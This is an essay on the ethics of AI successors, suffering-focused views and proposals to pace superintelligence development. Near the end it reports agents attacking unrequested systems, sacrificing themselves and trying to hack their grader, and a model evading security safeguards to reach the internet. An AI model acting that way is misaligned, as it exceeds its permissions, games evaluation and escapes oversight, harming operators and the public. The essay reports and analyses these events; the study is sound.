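In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), Barnett starts from total utilitarianism, under which it doesn't matter whose well-being increases. An unaligned AI could achieve its goals and be happy too, so a utilitarian has no obvious reason to prefer an aligned one. Barnett concludes that, in utilitarian terms, alignment work may be roughly neutral, and so may delaying AI to allow time for that work.

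He suspects that people who disagree care about the survival of the species itself, not only the people who belong to it, a view he calls "human species preservationism". He says someone who holds this view would postpone a cure for ageing by a century to reduce the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, even though billions of people would die as a result. He also points out that, unless medicine defeats ageing, everyone now alive will die and be replaced by later generations of humans anyway.

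| Moral view | Value of alignment work, according to Barnett | Value of delaying AI for safety, according to Barnett |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | Unclear, plausibly neutral | Unclear, plausibly neutral |
| Human species preservationism | Clearly good | Clearly good if AI poses any non-negligible risk to the species |
| Concern for people now alive | Clearly good | Probably bad if the risk of extinction is below one in three |

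Barnett rejects the second view as discrimination by species. That leaves the interests of people now alive, which he thinks favor speed.

His limit of one in three is too high. It comes from one version of Jones's model and applies only if the alternative is never having the AI. If the risk is 33 percent and a year of safety work would remove a tenth of it, waiting a year would save on average 3.3 percent of the people now alive, while only about 0.75 percent would die during that year. Barnett accepts that a brief pause could benefit living people if it made AI much safer, but he doubts that it would.

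His case is stronger when the risk is low. In one exchange, he supposed that the risk was 2 percent, that a ten-year pause would halve it, and that AI could have saved everyone who died during the pause. The pause would then save 1 percent of the population on average but lose about 680 million people, or 8.3 percent.

In *A reflection on the posts I have written*, Barnett calls human extinction a "devastating tragedy" and says he doesn't want an AI to replace him or anyone else by force. He denies only that the loss would be astronomical.

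But for a utilitarian, the loss is astronomical unless the AI civilization would be almost exactly as good as the human one, or better. If it would be 99 percent as good, and either would last a billion years, a takeover would lose the equivalent of ten million years of human civilization. A year's delay would then be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of a takeover by one in ten million. Barnett's conclusion therefore depends on our having no reason, on balance, to expect the AI successors' future to be worse than ours, not just on the possibility that they would flourish.

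### Would the successors be conscious?

If AI systems feel nothing, a galaxy full of them may be worth no more than an empty one. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander writes that erasing consciousness from the universe might be a total loss. He hopes that any mind clever enough to outcompete us would be at least as conscious as we are, but thinks consciousness might come with only a few kinds of information processing. He adds that consciousness in people seems closely linked to brain waves, and that existing AI has nothing like them.

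Barnett doubts that consciousness is so rare. Many people believe that octopuses are conscious, and the last ancestor octopuses share with us was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago, so consciousness probably evolved more than once. Most theories also explain consciousness by how a mind handles information. According to global workspace theory, for example, a thought becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialized systems at once, and a computer might do the same.

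The octopus is weak evidence about whether computers could be conscious, because octopuses and people both think with living nerve cells. It suggests that a conscious brain needn't be laid out like ours, but not that something without a brain could be conscious. The theories are more relevant, though nobody has confirmed any of them even for people.

Even moderate doubt about whether AI successors would be conscious matters morally. Suppose they have a 70 percent chance of being conscious and would live lives as good as ours if they were. Their future would then be worth 70 percent of ours on average, so a takeover would lose the equivalent of 300 million years of a billion-year future. To make up the difference, conscious successors would need lives over 40 percent better than ours. That might happen, since engineers could in principle design a mind that enjoys life far more than we do,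 but it would be odd to count on it.

Barnett's best reply is that a future under human control would also be full of AI systems doing most of the work. The comparison then depends on whether aligned systems would be more conscious than unaligned ones, and he sees little reason to expect this because developers would train both in much the same way. The reply fails if no AI can be conscious, because then only the future under human control would have anyone to enjoy it.

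Some utilitarians don't think a being must be conscious to matter morally. Preference utilitarians care about whether beings get what they want, so an AI with complex goals might count even if it felt nothing. Barnett leans toward this view. Not all of his opponents can argue that AI has no inner life, either. According to survey results posted in reply to his *Reflection*, 37 percent of effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) who ranked AI risk as a top priority agreed that most of the future's expected value lies in the experiences of digital or other nonbiological minds, while 30 percent disagreed. Effective altruists overall disagreed by about two to one.

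If AI systems matter morally, that is a further reason to build them carefully. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2024) argues that it would be extremely hard to create AI without either endangering humanity or mistreating AI that deserves moral consideration. For instance, confining a system and altering its goals may protect people, but we would think it monstrous to do this to a person. A delay could give people time to work out what they owe to such systems, so the premise that AI can be conscious does not by itself favor haste.

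### What would they do with the galaxy?

Conscious successors might still produce little of value. Alexander imagines an AI that turns the galaxy into paperclips, makes no art and does science only to make paperclips faster. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom Barnett quotes, says people who welcome AI successors tend to think of them as humanity's children. He thinks it would be just as accurate to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through space to maximize its profits.

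Barnett answers that a strange goal doesn't necessarily make a life worthless. A person who longs for a luxury watch may get real satisfaction from owning one, and an AI might get as much from a paperclip. He also expects AI goals to be less alien, because developers train AI largely on human data, which is full of human ideas about what is worth having.

He also doesn't think people would use the galaxy especially well. Few people are utilitarians, and most would spend their resources on themselves and their families before creating happy strangers. People have bred billions of farm animals, but mainly for food.

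One of Barnett's readers objected that nearly all future value would come from those who set out to create it, and very little from the side effects of ordinary consumption. Suppose resources devoted to creating good lives produce a thousand times as much well-being as the same resources used for anything else. A civilization that devoted 1 percent of its resources to this would then produce about eleven times as much well-being as one that devoted none. To answer the objection, Barnett would have to show that an AI civilization is as likely as a human one to include a minority devoted to creating good lives.

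An AI civilization might be a worthy successor to humanity if its members had learned their values from us. But an AI that had killed eight billion people to get its way would be a poor candidate. A ruthless utilitarian might conceivably do this, but so would almost any system that cared nothing for the welfare of others, and there are many more ways to build an indifferent system than a utilitarian one.

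### Is it wrong to prefer humans?

Another reply to Barnett is that morality does not have to be neutral between species. One reader told him that human civilization was worth more than an AI civilization that had killed everyone. Another argued that we share genes and culture with the next generation, so its values will be much closer to ours than an AI's would be, and that we have obligations to our successors that we can't meet by giving their inheritance to a machine.

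Barnett asks such critics to replace "human values" with "North American values" and see whether the argument still sounds fair. He compares people who put the species above its members to nationalists who care more about the nation's survival than about the people living in it.

Barnett also offers a choice between two futures. In the first, everyone now alive gets a hundred years of utopia and then dies painlessly, after which conscious aliens settle the Earth. In the second, everyone now alive has two hellish years and dies in pain, but new humans replace them. He suspects most people would choose the first, even though humanity goes extinct in it.

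They probably would, but the choice shows only that people care about things besides the species. A better test would give people alive today the same hundred good years in both cases and ask whether humans or aliens should come next. Someone who chose humans might want their language, music and family to continue, and would not be sacrificing anyone now alive to an abstraction.

Partiality to humanity is therefore easier to defend than Barnett allows. But anyone who openly prefers humans concedes his claim that the usual case for delay is not purely utilitarian. They can still support delay, but they can't rely on the utilitarian's astronomical numbers. They have to say how much humanity's survival is worth compared with the lives of people who will die while waiting.

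### The alien fleet

Alexander's own objection applies whatever the successors are like. He imagines a fleet of aliens coming to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are and presumably conscious, with hopes and dreams of their own. He bets that almost anyone would still want humanity to fight back. He thinks wanting this is no more bigoted than a Native American not wanting English colonists to wipe out their people, because the victims have rights to life, liberty and property. He would be most willing to accept AI successors if they did not take over by force.

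A critic replying to Barnett's *Reflection* made the same point more harshly, writing that if it is fine to exterminate people as long as their replacements are happier, genocide could be fine too. Barnett answered that he had never called extinction fine. He then made a similar accusation against advocates of a pause, saying that many of them have told him a pause could be worth billions of premature deaths for the sake of future people who may never exist.

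The appeal to rights is a strong reply to anyone who would welcome a violent takeover. It is less useful for deciding how long to wait, because the people whose rights a takeover would violate may also die of disease during a delay. Someone who thinks killing is worse than letting die will accept a longer delay than Barnett would, but rights alone don't justify waiting centuries to remove a very small amount of risk.

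### Waiting to find out

Several of Barnett's critics think we should wait until we know whether AI successors would be better or worse than us. If people build an aligned AI first, they can study the question and still hand over the galaxy later, but nobody can reverse the decision if an unaligned AI kills everyone.

Barnett says that ignorance gives us no more reason to default to delay than to acceleration. AI might develop better values than ours, in which case a delay could entrench worse ones.

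Suppose an AI civilization is equally likely to be worthless or twice as good as a human one. The two are equal on average, so Barnett is right that a utilitarian who had to choose today would have no preference. But if people could wait, find out how good the AI civilization would be, and then choose the better of the two, the average outcome would be 50 percent better than choosing either one today. Not knowing which civilization would be better is therefore a reason to value the chance to learn, even when it gives no reason to favor either one.

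Barnett doubts people would use the chance well. Most are not utilitarians, so they might learn that AI successors would be better and still keep the galaxy for themselves. If they let AI replace them in only one such case out of ten, the gain would drop from 50 percent to 5 percent. That is still worth 50 million years of a billion-year future. But the gain would disappear if the delay also led to controls that made the future permanently 5 percent worse, and Barnett thinks enforcing a pause would require large-scale surveillance and coercion.

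Another reader suggested using a pause to improve AI, regardless of who ends up in charge, for example by studying which systems cooperate peacefully. Barnett replied that having more time does not guarantee that people will use it better, and that alignment work might build existing prejudices into the machines. He conceded that a short pause of known length might do some good if it were spent entirely on improving AI and had no other downsides.

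### A duty to build our successors

Barnett argues only that replacement might not be an astronomical loss, but some people say we ought to bring it about. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, attributes to Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, the view that humanity has a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. (Shapiro once held a similar view but no longer does.) In September 2025 Faggella held a symposium in New York on building a "Worthy Successor". According to the Vox article *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, when former congressman Brad Carson told the audience that he wanted AI to remain a tool, Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson.

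The philosopher Émile Torres worked out a utilitarian version of the duty much earlier, in *When Mass Suicide Might be Morally Right* (2014). Torres supposes that a superintelligence could be happier than a person by as much as a person is happier than a guinea pig. If preventing happy future people from existing is a terrible loss, so is failing to create such a mind. Torres concludes that if one superintelligence could feel more happiness than all of humanity combined, and it enjoyed torturing and killing people, a utilitarian would have to let it. Many readers will take this as a reason to reject utilitarianism.

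Even someone who accepts the duty has little reason to hurry. The duty rules out relinquishment, but the reasoning in *Astronomical Waste* favors waiting for as long as that makes a worthy successor more likely.

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) proposes giving AI control. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that if people keep making the decisions, the future would achieve less than 1 percent of its possible value, because they would get hard moral questions wrong or ignore the answers. AI systems that reason carefully about ethics might do far better. But Bentham's Bulldog would first want strong evidence that these systems were not scheming, would revise their values for good reasons, and had already succeeded at lower-stakes work such as running a company. Gathering that evidence would take time. The essay is mostly about whether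 to hand over control, not when, though Bentham's Bulldog does worry somewhat that short-term efforts to prevent a handover could make it less likely ever to happen.

Handing control to a benevolent AI is different from letting it replace us, since people could go on living under its care. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports that many people in San Francisco's AI circles regard such a handover as one of the better outcomes. An employee of a leading AI company told her that he did not want this but saw no other option once superintelligence existed. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) says that Amodei rejected the idea in late November but argues that his earlier writing supports it.

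Others want successors who are continuous with themselves. Torres (2026) argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that many technologists reject replacement by a separate AI but hope to merge with machines or upload their minds to computers. They need an aligned superintelligence to do this, and they need to be alive when it arrives, so they face the same conflict between safety and speed as anyone else who hopes it will save them from death.

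### How bad is extinction?

In 2025 Torres published a paper on whether it would be bad for a superintelligence to kill everyone. Torres separates the process of *going extinct*, in which people may suffer and die early, from the condition of *being extinct*, in which no people remain. Almost everyone agrees that a violent extinction would be bad for those who went through it, but philosophers disagree about whether the absence of people afterward also matters.

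On what Torres calls an *equivalence view*, the replacement of humanity by AI would not matter in itself, because extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early deaths it causes. If an AI used honest arguments to persuade everyone to stop having children, and humanity died out over 120 years, nothing bad would necessarily have happened. Torres, who broadly holds this view, still thinks a violent extinction would be worse than other disasters of similar size, because people who knew that everything was ending would lose the consolation that life goes on.

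For anyone who holds an equivalence view and counts all early deaths alike, a year's delay must still lower the risk of human extinction by about 0.75 percentage points to break even, or somewhat less if despair would make the end especially terrible. This is true whether or not the AI goes on to build a splendid civilization.

On a *further-loss view*, being extinct is bad in itself or because of what it prevents, and the implications for timing depend on what is lost. For a utilitarian, the loss is future well-being, which AI might supply. Some longtermists define "humanity" broadly enough to include AI. Bostrom has used the word for all intelligent life that originates on Earth, so by his definition a superintelligence could kill every human being without making humanity extinct. Two people who agree that we must prevent human extinction may therefore want different outcomes.

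Other losses are harder for AI to make good. Torres mentions art, friendship, family celebrations, the memory of the dead and projects that earlier generations left unfinished. An AI could complete our physics, but it couldn't continue our families. One may also think, as the philosopher Hans Jonas did, that the world must go on containing beings who can take moral responsibility, or simply that humanity is worth preserving for its own sake. (A sufficiently thoughtful AI might satisfy Jonas, but not someone who values humanity in particular.)

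These views favor more caution than counting deaths alone does, though how much more depends on the weight given to the loss of humanity. If the end of humanity adds a loss as bad as the deaths of everyone alive, the break-even figure for a year's delay falls by half, to less than 0.4 percentage points. If the added loss is ten times as bad as those deaths, the figure falls to about 0.07. Someone who loves humanity and gives its loss this much weight can accept a delay of decades without believing in trillions of future lives.

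The remaining position is *pro-extinctionism*, the view that it would be better if there were no more people, usually because life contains so much suffering or because people destroy the natural world. Most pro-extinctionists oppose killing. The philosopher David Benatar, for instance, thinks humanity should die out only through people choosing not to have children. Someone with his view has no reason to welcome a lethal launch and little reason to want a successful one that would fill the galaxy with people, so relinquishment would suit them better than a launch at any date.

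## What follows if preventing suffering comes first?

*Suffering-focused ethics* is the family of views that give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness. Most people who hold these views do not agree with Benatar that humanity should die out. Some think advanced technology could abolish suffering, and others fear it will spread suffering across the galaxy. People with these views have strong reasons both to hurry and to wait, because there is already an enormous amount of suffering on Earth, and a superintelligence could either end it or create far more.

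### How much priority?

The simplest version is *strict negative utilitarianism*. *The world destruction argument* (Knutsson, 2019) defines it as the view that an act is right if and only if no alternative would lead to less suffering in total. Happiness then has value only when it keeps someone from suffering. Knutsson finds this plausible because, on careful reflection, he cannot recall any experience that was better than neutral. Many people would say they can, and he admits he is unsure what more to say to them.

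Other views count happiness but give suffering more weight. On a *threshold view*, happiness can make up for headaches and boredom, but no amount of it can make up for torture. People who hold such views often cite Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on keeping one child in misery in a basement. Some citizens leave the city after they learn about the child.

To see how the versions differ, suppose superintelligence leads to a future in which 99 percent of people live wonderful lives and 1 percent live in constant agony. Suppose also that each life of agony is as bad as each wonderful life is good, before suffering gets any extra weight.

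| View | Is this future better than an empty one? |
|---|---|
| Traditional utilitarianism | Yes |
| Suffering counts 10 times as much as happiness | Yes |
| Suffering counts 1,000 times as much as happiness | No |
| Threshold view | No, if the agony is above the threshold |
| Strict negative utilitarianism | No |

If the same future contained a thousand times as many people, those who answer yes would think it even better and those who answer no would think it even worse.

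### The suffering that haste could end

Vinding's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023) says that around 200 million people put their lives in the worst category of a 2017 happiness survey. But people are a small minority of the beings who may be suffering. Sotala and Gloor's *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) cites an estimate that people slaughtered 68 billion animals for food in 2012, about 1,100 times the number of people who now die each year, and Vinding adds more than a trillion fish.

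Not all of these animals have bad lives. Knutsson reports how two experts, the agricultural economist F. Bailey Norwood and the animal welfare specialist Sara Shields, rated the lives of American farm animals from −10 to 10. They gave beef cattle 6 and 2, respectively, and caged hens −8 and −7. For chickens raised for meat, which are far more numerous than cattle, Norwood gave 3 and Shields −8. These scores are judgment calls, so the total suffering on farms is much less certain than the number of animals.

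Wild animals may suffer more than all of these together, a view Vinding (2022) expresses in *Far From Omelas*. Many species have far more young than can survive. If a pair of fish produces a thousand young and the population stays the same size, about 998 of them die before replacing their parents, often because they starve or are eaten. Nobody has measured this suffering, and its extent depends heavily on whether very young fish and insects can feel anything.

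In *The hedonistic imperative*, the British philosopher David Pearce (1995) proposed using genetic engineering and nanotechnology to remove unpleasant experience from every living thing. The first steps would strengthen the brain's dopamine and serotonin systems, which affect pleasure and calm. Gene therapy would later remove the genetic basis of suffering.

Animals and people would still need something like pain to make them pull away from a fire. Pearce thinks a drop in pleasure could serve that purpose. In an interview with Raal (2025), *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness*, he puts today's feelings on a scale from −10 to +10 and imagines replacing them with a range from +70 to +100. Someone at +70 would have a reason to change what they were doing but still feel far better than anyone does now. For wild animals, he suggests gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a population faster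 than ordinary inheritance would.

In *The Abolitionist Project*, Pearce (2009) recalled predicting that the last unpleasant experience would occur within the next thousand years or so. He told Raal that one could already sketch a hundred-year plan to end suffering, but he doubted that society would carry it out. Pearce does not call for faster AI, and he hopes for a superintelligence made up of people who have improved their own genes and brains. But suppose AI could complete in 20 years a programme that would otherwise take 100. At the 2012 rate, people would slaughter about 5.4 trillion farm animals during the extra 80 years the slower programme would take.

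This argument's weak point is that people already have the means to prevent much of this suffering. They could close factory farms without a superintelligence. Similarly, Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that 795 million people were going hungry while a third of all food went to waste.

Supporters of haste can reply that technology makes it easier to be kind. Sotala and Gloor describe an argument that people who cause suffering are usually "not evil, just lazy", and would give up factory farming if growing meat from cells were more efficient. Pearce points out that surgeons adopted anaesthesia without first agreeing on a moral theory, and that religious opposition lasted little more than 15 years. These are good reasons to hurry research on cultured meat, but weaker reasons to hurry superintelligence, since food scientists may be able to develop cultured meat without it.

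### How superintelligence could multiply suffering

A *suffering risk*, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has happened on Earth. Sotala and Gloor argue that just as some fates are worse than death for a person, some could be worse than extinction for a civilization. Even if only a small fraction of a galaxy's inhabitants were in agony, they could outnumber everyone who has ever suffered on Earth. Sotala and Gloor describe several ways a superintelligence could cause suffering on this scale.

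One risk is *suffering subroutines*, programs that can feel pain and run inside a larger system. Pain seems to have evolved because it is a simple way to control behavior, and a superintelligence that needed vast numbers of robots or software workers might give them pain for the same reason. It might have less use for their happiness, because joy encourages people to play, explore and develop their own abilities, and it might not want that from obedient workers.

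A superintelligence might also simulate conscious beings to learn from them. It could create and destroy simulated people to study psychology, or rerun evolution, including the suffering of wild animals, to estimate how common intelligent life is. Sotala and Gloor follow Bostrom in calling this *mind crime*.

Conflict between powerful systems could also cause vast suffering. If one superintelligence cared about suffering, a rival could create miserable minds, or threaten to, to force concessions. Building a compassionate AI is therefore not enough if indifferent rivals can blackmail it.

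The last route is a *near miss*, in which developers specify human values almost correctly. They might instruct an AI to give every living person a galaxy and let them do whatever they like there. Most people would probably rule decently, but a few sadists could torture more beings than have ever lived on Earth. Another near miss would be an AI that cared only about humans, which might ignore the suffering of every other kind of mind.

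Near misses in AI alignment complicate the usual case for delay. An AI with goals completely unlike ours might fill space with machines that feel nothing, whereas an AI that almost shared our values would probably create many conscious beings. Safety work that turned the first kind of AI into the second could reduce the risk of extinction while increasing the risk of vast suffering. Sotala and Gloor still expect alignment research to help overall, because most people don't want a future full of suffering.

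They also think an aligned superintelligence could prevent s-risks that would arise without it. In a competitive economy of digital minds, for example, anxious workers might be the most productive, and anyone who treated them better would go out of business. Advanced technology could also let people keep prisoners alive indefinitely to punish them. A superintelligence with no serious rivals could forbid both. If these dangers were close, they would be a reason to build an aligned superintelligence soon, but most of them depend on technology that a delay would probably postpone too.

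Nearly all of these scenarios require computers that can suffer. Pearce doubts computers ever will, because he thinks a digital computer cannot combine separate bits of experience into a single mind. If he is right, most of the s-risks disappear and the case for haste becomes much stronger. But his view rests on a disputed theory that consciousness depends on quantum effects in the brain, and he says he could be wrong. Someone who thinks Pearce is 90 percent likely to be right should still take the 10 percent chance of error seriously, because so many minds might be at stake.

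Other arguments are more hopeful. Few people want suffering for its own sake, and a civilization that could settle the galaxy would probably know how to make life good. Sotala and Gloor cite the researcher Carl Shulman, who argued that if civilizations used some of their resources to produce extreme pleasure or extreme suffering, even a slight preference for kindness could lead to more pleasure than suffering overall. That would reassure a traditional utilitarian, but it would do little to reassure someone who thinks pleasure cannot make up for agony.

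### Would settling space make things worse?

Most of the future's possible suffering, like most of its possible happiness, lies beyond Earth. Brian Tomasik, one of the first researchers to study s-risks, thinks settling space would probably do more harm than good. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), he estimates a roughly 70 percent chance that it would cause more suffering than it prevented. This estimate is a personal judgment and leaves out happiness.

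Settlers might bring animals to other planets or simulate whole ecosystems for research or entertainment. In *Will Space Colonization Multiply Wild-Animal Suffering?*, Tomasik (2014) worries that this would reproduce predation and disease wherever people went.

The main hope on the other side is *cosmic rescue missions*, Pearce's term for missions to relieve the suffering of animals on other planets. Tomasik is doubtful, partly because nobody has found such animals and, if they exist, people might prefer to leave them alone.

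More importantly, a civilization that captured most of a star's energy could run far more minds than the star's planets ever supported. Tomasik therefore expects settlement to increase suffering even if every reachable planet needed rescuing and settlers wanted to help. His argument assumes that at least a small share of the new minds would suffer. If engineers could build minds that never felt worse than +70 on Pearce's scale, adding more of them would not increase suffering.

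Tomasik also considers whether humans should settle space before someone crueler does. Suppose compassionate humans would cause half as much suffering as a typical alien civilization, while people without compassion, or a rogue AI, would cause as much as the aliens. If there is an even chance that compassionate humans end up in charge, settlement from Earth would on average cause three-quarters as much suffering as alien settlement. It would be worthwhile only if the chance that aliens would otherwise take the same region were above 75 percent. Tomasik thinks it is hard to be that confident, since we have no evidence of aliens.

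### A small chance of a very bad future

A simple calculation shows why people who take s-risks seriously can favor caution despite the amount of suffering today. Let one unit be all the suffering on Earth in a year, and suppose that without superintelligence it would continue at the same level for a million years. Launching a superintelligence has a 99 percent chance of ending it and a 1 percent chance of leading to a very bad future containing a billion units, as much as a thousand Earths would produce in a million years.

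Relinquishment would lead to a million units of suffering. A launch would lead to ten million on average, because it has a 1 percent chance of causing a billion. Launching is therefore worse by nine million units, even though it would almost certainly go well.

Now suppose there are also a billion units of suffering on other planets, and a successful launch has some chance of ending them.

| Chance that a successful launch relieves suffering elsewhere | Expected relief elsewhere | Launching compared with relinquishment |
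|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 9 million units more suffering |
| 0.5% | 5 million units | 4 million units more |
| 1% | 10 million units | 1 million units less |
| 10% | 99 million units | 90 million units less |

Launching is better than relinquishment if there is at least about a 1 in 110 chance that our successors would help the sufferers. That chance may be harder to reach than it sounds, because the sufferers would have to exist, and our successors would have to find them, want to help them and know how.

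The possibility of rescue gives much less support to haste. If the chance of rescue is 10 percent and the suffering elsewhere is spread evenly over the million years, a one-year delay allows about 100 units of suffering, one on Earth and the rest elsewhere. The delay is still worthwhile if it turns the very bad future into a successful launch in just 1 case out of 11 million. If there were no one to rescue, 1 in a billion would be enough.

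These numbers are invented, and a critic of fanaticism could object to letting tiny probabilities decide everything. By the same calculation, a one-year delay would be a mistake if it raised the chance of a very bad future by 1 in 11 million.

### Would such views welcome extinction?

If only suffering matters, a painless end to all life would seem the best possible outcome. The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised this objection to his own theory in 1955, and R. N. Smart raised it in English three years later. Pearce accepts the implication in theory. He told Raal that he would press a hypothetical "off-switch" for all suffering, though in practice he wants the law to protect the sanctity of life.

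The objection applies most strongly to strict negative utilitarians, because they would have to end even a paradise to prevent one mild pain. Threshold views avoid that conclusion, but the objection may still apply to them to some extent, because any large civilization will probably contain some torture. In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) tries to revise negative utilitarianism so that it no longer implies a duty to end all sentient life, by basing it on needs instead of pleasure and pain.

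Knutsson replies that traditional utilitarianism has implications at least as bad, because it would require killing everyone painlessly if slightly happier beings would take their place. He thinks killing to prevent suffering is less objectionable than killing to create more happiness, just as most people accept killing an injured animal to end its suffering. This is a fair reply to traditional utilitarians, but it doesn't answer people who think killing everyone is wrong whatever the results.

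Even a strict negative utilitarian has little reason to welcome a lethal superintelligence. Knutsson points out that an AI that killed everyone, unlike an engineered virus, would probably expand into space and create many more beings that could suffer. Most suffering might therefore come after an AI takeover, whereas the off-switch in the thought experiment ends all suffering.

Human extinction from another cause would not end suffering either. Wild animals would survive and might become more numerous, and nobody would be left to help them. Another intelligent species might eventually evolve and settle space with less compassion than we have. If there are sufferers on other planets, they would also lose any chance of rescue by humans.

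Cooperation is another reason not to seek extinction. Tomasik thinks people who oppose space settlement have almost no chance of stopping it, because those who develop the technology will hold most of the power. He would rather compromise by letting others pursue their hopes for the galaxy if they take precautions against suffering. He also fears that an aggressive campaign would make people despise anyone who talked about reducing suffering. This argument depends on opponents having little power, so it might not restrain someone who could destroy the world.

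Moral uncertainty provides some of the missing restraint, because someone who thinks happiness might matter has a reason not to destroy every chance of it. If humanity survives, later generations can think about the question for longer and still decide not to settle space. Tomasik warns against relying too much on this argument, because the people who end up in control may not be thoughtful or kind.

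### Changing what gets built

Delay by itself does little about s-risks. If the very bad future in the example began ten years later but ended on the same date, that would avoid ten years of suffering out of a million. Reducing the suffering in it by 1 percent would avoid the equivalent of ten thousand years. This is the main reason many people in this camp focus more on what kind of AI people build than on when they build it.

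One technical proposal, from Sotala and Gloor, is to give an AI a simple fallback goal that takes over if its main goal fails a safety check. Preventing a failed system from creating vast suffering may be much easier than getting every detail of human values right. But the fallback goal should not simply be to reduce suffering, because rivals could then blackmail the AI by threatening to cause more.

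Yudkowsky proposed keeping a complete description of human values out of the AI system. If an AI had such a description and was supposed to maximize those values, one reversed sign in its code might make it try to minimize them instead. Without the description, it would lack the information needed to produce the worst outcomes. Researchers could also study what makes a mind suffer, so that developers could avoid building minds that do.

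The speed of development still affects whether anyone has time for this work. Tomasik's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013), argues that developers racing each other are less likely to include protections against simulations and subroutines that suffer. He imagines people in the Middle Ages advancing quickly enough to build a general AI. Their morals and institutions would have improved too, but they would have missed centuries of learning how to live with people unlike themselves.

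Tomasik concludes that faster technology is probably harmful on the whole, with many exceptions. The internet, for instance, spreads understanding as well as technical skill, and economic growth may make countries more peaceful. He favors a form of differential development that advances philosophy, social science and international cooperation ahead of the most powerful technologies. He especially wants to slow work on artificial consciousness, because he can imagine companies selling violent video games whose characters really feel pain.

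Vinding is less sure that slowing AI would help. In *Thoughts on AI pause*, he calls it highly uncertain whether any realistic pause would be beneficial overall, and he thinks most advocates of a pause are overconfident. He does not oppose campaigning for one, but he expects other work to reduce more suffering. One concern is that a pause might give more groups time to catch up, which could leave several rival superintelligences able to threaten each other.

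## Would a delay make the outcome safer in practice?

Vinding doubts that a realistic pause would do much good, and anyone who argues for delay on moral grounds has to answer a similar doubt. Waiting helps only if people use the time to make superintelligence safer and the delay does not create new dangers that cancel the gain. Until recently there was little evidence on either point, partly because AI systems were too weak for anyone to learn much from them.

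### From a pause to pacing

More than 30,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asking laboratories to pause for six months. Roussel and colleagues note that the letter warned that competition was pushing laboratories to cut corners on safety. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense at the time because nobody could say what to do with it. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of serious deception or cyberattacks. He writes that using them to study the dangers of AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

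That is a good reason not to pause for the sake of experiments, but governments could have used the time to start setting up inspections or negotiating with each other, neither of which required a dangerous model to exist yet. However, an early pause that achieved little might have made people less willing to pause later, when it would do more good.

By September 2026, two things had convinced Amodei that AI companies should slow down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. Second, a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He calls this the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, after a company that hosts AI models. Some agents sacrificed themselves so that the group would succeed, and the group tried to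 hack the program grading it. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet.

The same models make much better research subjects than those of 2023. Amodei calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong, so he now expects an extra year or two to be useful. His September plan starts by placing outside evaluators in each company. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments.

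Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He thinks developers can make the risks very small through the right choices. He still considers stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first and because the benefits are so great. Instead, he proposes a federal law that would require:

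- a risk assessment each time a company starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally
- tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders
- evaluators with roughly the same access as employees
- a speed limit on using AI to improve AI
- pacing of the frontier as a whole

For the speed limit, he suggests making a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.

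Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has also postponed pretraining, the first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks for its next models. It is moving more than 100 people to alignment, security and safeguards, including several senior leaders of its work on capabilities. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards to reach the internet. On the day Amodei's sequel appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become.

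### How much time would these measures buy?

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the development of AI, has estimated how long several measures would delay dangerous AI. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the delay from Amodei's proposals. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's computing power that may be spent on making AI more capable. Companies would publish how they use their chips, and independent auditors would verify these reports.

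| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| A 14-day wait before each new model may help improve the next | 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| A 60-to-90-day wait | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively |
| A 15 percent cap on computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year |

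The six-week postponement delays the singularity by only a few days because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while the training run is on hold. At 170,000 deaths a day, a three-day delay would lead to at most about half a million deaths. By the earlier calculation, it would need to lower the risk of extinction by only 0.006 percentage points to break even. A hundred capable people moving to safety work might lower the risk that much even without a delay.

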